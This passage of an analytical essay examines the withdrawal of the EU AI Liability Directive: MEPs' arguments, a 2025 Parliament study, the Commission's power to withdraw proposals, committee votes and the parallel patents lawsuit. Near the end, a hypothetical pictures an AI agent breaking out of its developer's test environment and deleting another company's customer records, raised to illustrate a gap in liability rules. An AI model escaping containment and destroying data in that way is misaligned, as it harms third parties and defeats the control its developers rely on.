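He also asks what happens when a manufacturer fails to instruct users properly. This example is weaker because courts already consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it is defective under the new Product Liability Directive. A patient injured because the manual for an automatic insulin pump left out a vital warning could sue the manufacturer without proving fault. The AI Liability Directive might have helped with losses that product liability excludes, since poor transparency was one of the breaches a claimant could rely on. But its presumption connected the breach to the system's output, so it would have been of little use if the patient had misunderstood a correct reading from the pump.

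His best example is mismanaged deployment. Suppose a warehouse operator doesn't monitor its robots as the instructions require, and one of them runs into a visitor. Product liability normally applies to the manufacturer, not to a company that only uses the robot. Under the withdrawn directive, if the robot's AI was high-risk, the visitor could have asked the court to order disclosure of the operator's records. Bertolini lists failure to monitor a system among the breaches a claimant could have used against the company deploying it. The court could then have presumed that the poor monitoring caused the robot's movement.

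Even so, causation might have been hard to prove when a person and a machine shared control. Bertolini imagines a car with an optional self-driving mode that leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. The driver may have switched the system off or ignored a warning to take over. Unless the court treated the whole car as the AI system, the victim would have had to establish what happened before relying on a presumption meant to make causation easier to prove. Motor insurance would usually pay here, but the same difficulty could arise in a hospital or a factory.

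But Bertolini probably makes the directive look narrower than it was. He says the presumption applied only if the defendant had broken an AI-specific rule, not traffic rules or professional standards. The Commission's proposal referred more generally to duties of care under EU or national law, and gave the rules on operating drones as an example. His reading fits claims over high-risk systems better, because the proposal limited which breaches those claimants could rely on.

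Lagodinsky's last example is an application that somebody builds privately with generative AI. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write AI software for his garden robot, which then enters his neighbour's garden and injures her dog. The AI Liability Directive would have done little for her. A garden robot is unlikely to be high-risk, so she would probably have had no right to disclosure of evidence. The man might well have met one of the conditions for presuming causation against a private user, but she would also have had to show that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. She might do just as well with an ordinary negligence claim, since she knows whose robot it was.

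Lagodinsky also overstated how much the directive would have helped claimants prove fault. He said its tools were "disclosure duties and rebuttable presumptions of fault". But the main presumption concerned causation, and courts would have presumed fault only when a defendant disobeyed an order about evidence. His description fits Parliament's 2020 resolution better.

### Voss's defence and the July 2025 study

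Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP and by then Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Liability Directive, made much the same case. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and wrote on LinkedIn that a patchwork of 27 legal systems would suffocate European start-ups and benefit only large technology companies. Nannini reports that the post disappeared within a day and assumes that the EPP leadership had pressured Voss. Lagodinsky's position was therefore not unique to the Greens, although Voss's party was divided.

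Voss had been less certain in July 2024. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, he was concerned about overlaps with the Product Liability Directive but thought there were enough "loopholes" to justify continuing.

Voss also made an argument that isn't in Lagodinsky's article. In a letter to the Commission on 7 April 2025, he and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei said that negotiators had given up important safeguards in the AI Act because they expected the liability directive to cover them. If so, the withdrawal undid part of a political bargain. This objection is more specific than the complaint about 27 legal systems, and it doesn't depend on the directive producing uniform law. Voss and Benifei asked the Commission to include an updated liability proposal in its planned package of digital reforms.

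Bertolini criticised the directive much more strongly than either man did, in a study that Parliament published in July 2025 at JURI's request. He ranked four options. Strict liability for high-risk systems came first, followed by a rule that would presume fault in high-risk cases unless the defendant disproved it, modelled on Parliament's 2020 proposal for ordinary systems. Withdrawal came third, and keeping the directive unchanged came last.

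Under his preferred rule, the victim would claim from the company that provided the system or used it professionally, depending on which one they had dealt with. That company could then try to recover the money from others in the supply chain. EU law would set no caps on compensation, because €2 million could be far too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a driverless-car accident with several victims. Lagodinsky had also opposed EU caps in 2020. Lawyers writing for Inside Privacy note that the proposal would cover damage to the AI system itself and would drop the defence for defects nobody could have discovered.

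This would spare the rejected job applicant from having to prove that the training data was poor or that the employer had ignored the instructions. She would still have to show that she didn't get the job because of the low score, and national law would determine whether she could recover her lost salary.

Bertolini prefers withdrawal to the unchanged directive because both would leave national laws fragmented, but a weak directive would also get in the way of a better one. This part of the study is less convincing. He expects that after a withdrawal the EU would put the subject aside "for a long time", so it is unclear what opportunity the directive would have blocked. Article 5 of the directive would also have required the Commission to reconsider strict liability after five years. Bertolini had already recommended strict liability in a 2020 study for the same committee.

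The study nevertheless weakens Lagodinsky's case for the withdrawn directive. It supports his view that Europe needs common liability rules, but its recommendations are closer to what he and Voss negotiated in 2020 than to what they defended in 2025. Governments would probably not have accepted those recommendations. Bertolini suggests that a separate rule for high-risk systems might meet less resistance than changes affecting every national law on fault, but several governments had objected even to a limited right to see evidence.

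## Why did Parliament not reverse the withdrawal?

Parliament had no power to overrule the Commission. It could have asked the Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal, but in December 2025 its Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2 against doing so. By then most of the centre-right had turned against the directive, and the groups that still wanted it, including Greens/EFA, were backing a lawsuit over a different proposal.

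### When the Commission can withdraw a proposal

Article 293(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Commission alter a proposal as long as the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws, has not acted. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Council v Commission* (2015) that the Commission can also withdraw a proposal during that period.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) explained when the Commission can no longer withdraw a proposal. Parliament first adopts a position on the proposal. If the Council approves that position, the law is adopted and there is nothing left to withdraw. If the proposal goes to a second or third reading, it is also too late, because Parliament and the Council are then working from their own positions. The AI Liability Directive was still far from this point, because Parliament had not yet adopted a position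 on it.

The 2015 case concerned financial aid to countries outside the EU that were struggling to pay for imports and foreign debt. Parliament and the Council had to pass a separate law each time the EU gave such aid. The Commission proposed a general regulation in 2011 that would have let it approve the aid itself, but Parliament and the Council agreed to keep passing a law each time. The Commission withdrew the proposal in May 2013, and the Council sued with the support of ten governments.

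The Council lost, but the Court held that the Commission's power to withdraw proposals is not a veto over lawmaking. The Commission must give Parliament and the Council its reasons and, if they sue, support those reasons with "cogent evidence or arguments". It can withdraw a proposal if their amendments would defeat the proposal's purpose, but it must first take proper account of the concerns behind those amendments.

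Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling would restrain the Commission. European Law Blog's *Curtailing the Commission’s right to withdraw* (2015) suggested it might affect the Commission's policy of withdrawing proposals it considered unnecessary. Peers (2015) thought the procedural requirements were very easy to meet, since the Commission only had to announce its intentions at a negotiating meeting or to a Council working party. The facts of the case support Peers. The Commission's withdrawal letter cited Article 293(2) and gave no other explanation, but the Court accepted it because officials had explained the reasons at earlier meetings.

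### Would a lawsuit over the AI directive have succeeded?

The Commission withdrew the AI directive on the ground that Parliament and the Council were unlikely to agree on it, not that they had agreed on amendments that would defeat its purpose. The 2015 judgment did not decide whether this ground is sufficient. But even the Council, which wanted the power to withdraw proposals to be narrow, had argued in that case that the Commission could withdraw a proposal if a long lack of progress suggested it would fail. The AI directive had been under discussion for more than two years. Parliament could have replied that much of the delay was deliberate, because it had paused its work until the AI Act was finished.

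Parliament might have had a better argument about cooperation. In 2013 the Commission had offered a compromise and then warned the other institutions at four meetings that it might withdraw the aid proposal. In 2025 it announced its plan to withdraw the directive before Voss had published a draft report. Neither Parliament nor the Council had a settled position it could have changed to save the directive.

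However, almost eight months passed between the announcement and the formal withdrawal. Parliament could have used that time to adopt a position in favour of the directive and argue that an agreement was still possible, but its only committee vote on the text in those months went against the directive.

### How the groups divided

Voss planned to publish his draft on 4 June 2025, according to Parliament's official history of the proposal. JURI was due to vote in January 2026 and the full Parliament a month later.

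IMCO, the consumer protection committee, was preparing an opinion for JURI. In February its coordinators, who manage committee business for their political groups, voted to keep working on the file for the time being. *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Greens, the Left and the S&D wanted to continue. The EPP and the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) broadly supported scrapping the proposal. Bird & Bird adds that the liberal Renew group and the hard-right Patriots for Europe also rejected the proposal in IMCO.

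The coordinators' vote therefore kept the file open but did not show that a majority wanted the directive. Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve* described the odd situation of IMCO still examining a proposal that its own rapporteur, Złotowski, wanted to scrap.

On 20 May, IMCO adopted Złotowski's opinion by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The opinion asked JURI to propose rejecting the directive. The 15 votes against probably came mainly from the S&D, the Greens and the Left.

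JURI was free to ignore the opinion, but the opinion still damaged the case for the directive. The Commission had said it expected no agreement, and now a committee of Parliament had supported the Commission's position. The opinion would also have made it harder to persuade the Court that the Commission had ignored Parliament's wishes.

Voss warned of a "Wild West" in AI liability, according to Bird & Bird, while his group, the EPP, emphasised competitiveness and simpler regulation and wanted an assessment of the need for new rules before anyone proposed them. As rapporteur he could write a draft that supported the directive, but he would have struggled to get it through Parliament without the EPP, the largest group.

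The Council was unlikely to help. Kroet reported that its working party had no plans to discuss the withdrawal, and that governments had asked several times what the directive would add. Governments had gone to court in 2013 to protect a deal they had nearly completed with Parliament, but they had no such deal in 2025.

The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October, three months before JURI was due to vote on the directive.

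### The lawsuit over patents

The Commission withdrew a proposed regulation on standard-essential patents in the same official notice. These patents cover technology that a company must use to comply with a technical standard such as 5G or Wi-Fi. A firm that makes connected thermostats, for example, may need a licence from Nokia or Qualcomm to use the standard. Patent owners have to offer such licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but a small firm may not know whether the price is fair.

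The Commission's 2023 proposal on technology patents would have made the system more transparent and put the EU's intellectual property office in charge of helping the two sides negotiate, according to Genovese (2025), *European Parliament to take Commission to court over technology patents*. The Commission withdrew it for the same stated reason as the AI Liability Directive.

Parliament was in a much stronger position on the patents regulation because it had finished its first reading in February 2024. It had backed the regulation by 454 votes to 83, according to *334-294 majority of European Parliament votes to sue Commission* (2025), a report by the patent news site ip fray, which is critical of the lawsuit. The Council was holding the regulation up.

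Parliament filed the case, C-727/25, on 14 November 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026) summarises its two arguments:

- The Commission ended the legislative process too early, without legitimate grounds backed by cogent evidence, and so encroached on the powers of Parliament and the Council.
- It breached its duty of sincere cooperation by disregarding Parliament's concerns and failing to make its reasons clear.

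On 25 November the full Parliament voted by 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to maintain the lawsuit. All 49 Greens/EFA members who voted were in favour. The table compares each group's vote, from HowTheyVote.eu's *Decision to maintain the action before the Court of Justice*, with its reported view of the AI directive earlier that year.

| Group | View of the AI directive | For the patents lawsuit | Against | Abstained |
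|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | Continue | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | Continue | 116 | 6 | 0 |
| The Left | Continue | 34 | 1 | 1 |
| Renew | Reject | 56 | 10 | 0 |
| EPP | Mostly reject | 30 | 129 | 5 |
| ECR | Reject | 22 | 49 | 1 |
| Patriots for Europe | Reject | 6 | 72 | 1 |
| Other members | Not reported | 21 | 27 | 3 |

Some members may have supported the lawsuit to defend Parliament's powers rather than the patents regulation. Marion Walsmann, the German EPP member who drafted JURI's request to sue, told Genovese that she wanted to protect "Parliament's status as an equal co-legislator". Even so, she won over only 30 members of her own group.

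The 2015 judgment came 21 months after the Council sued. At the same pace, the Court would rule on the patents case in about August 2027. If Parliament won, the patents proposal would return to the Council, where it had already stalled.

### JURI's vote on 3 December

JURI then had to decide whether Parliament should also sue over the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week* that such a lawsuit would mirror the one over patents.

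The committee voted behind closed doors. According to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025), it adopted a recommendation not to sue by 20 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. The minutes list how each member voted on several other items, but not on this one. Lagodinsky and his Danish Green colleague Kira Marie Peter-Hansen took part in those other votes, so they may have cast the two votes against the recommendation, but they may also have supported it.

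The vote count shows that the recommendation not to sue had support beyond the right. Eight members of the S&D, the Greens and the Left took part in the recorded votes that day. If all eight also voted on this item, at least five of them supported the recommendation, since only three members voted against it or abstained.

In *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that firm opposition from the centre-right was decisive, and that progressive members gave up on the AI case to avoid harming another lawsuit, presumably the one over patents.

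Their caution was reasonable. The patents case depends on the argument that the Commission disregarded Parliament's position. Parliament had no position on the AI directive, and IMCO had asked for the proposal to be rejected. Suing over both could have made Parliament appear to object to withdrawals in general, which the Court had allowed in 2015.

A lawsuit over the AI directive would also have had trouble winning a vote of the full Parliament. Renew, which had opposed the AI directive, supplied 56 of the 334 votes for the patents lawsuit. If those 56 members had voted against a second lawsuit and everyone else had voted as before, it would have lost by 350 to 278. Voss might have persuaded some EPP members to support it, but he would have needed many.

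The Greens alone could not have changed the result in JURI. Of the 24 members who took part in the recorded votes that day, 11 belonged to the S&D, the Greens, the Left or Renew. Even if all 11 had wanted to sue, they would have needed support from the EPP or groups further to the right.

The decision is now effectively final, because an EU institution has only about two months after publication to challenge a withdrawal. A victory in the patents case would not bring back the AI directive, but it could make it harder for the Commission to withdraw proposals in future simply because it predicts that lawmakers won't agree.

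### Calls for a new law in 2026

Supporters of AI liability rules now need the Commission to make a new proposal. In October 2026, the Commission showed little sign of wanting to do so. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that when some members asked it to revive the directive, it defended the withdrawal.

The debate had become more urgent by then. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) linked the renewed calls for legislation to recent incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These incidents raised the question of who is responsible if a system causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Benifei, who had joined Voss in protesting against the withdrawal, argued for a new European approach.

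The current rules could leave a gap for harm caused during testing. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a developer's test environment and deletes another company's customer records. The second company could not claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which protects only natural persons and may not cover a system that is still being tested.

The withdrawn directive might have helped the company prove negligence, but it would have given the company a right to the developer's records only if the agent was high-risk. Those records might be the only way to find out what went wrong, so a new law would have to go further than the directive to deal with this properly.

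Greens/EFA members were still among those asking for an AI liability law. Van Sparrentak called for an AI liability act as an individual member, during a dispute among the centrist groups that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc quoted a Green member who rejected the idea that liability rules hold back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

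The comparison is a good argument for making producers pay for dangerous products, but EU product liability law already does that. The comparison is less relevant to people whose losses that law excludes, such as the rejected job applicant.

Parliament could formally ask for a proposal under Article 225, as it did in 2020. Such a request needs a majority of all its members, about 360 votes. The 2020 resolution on AI liability received 626 votes, but the coalition behind the patents lawsuit, which included most of Renew, had only 334.
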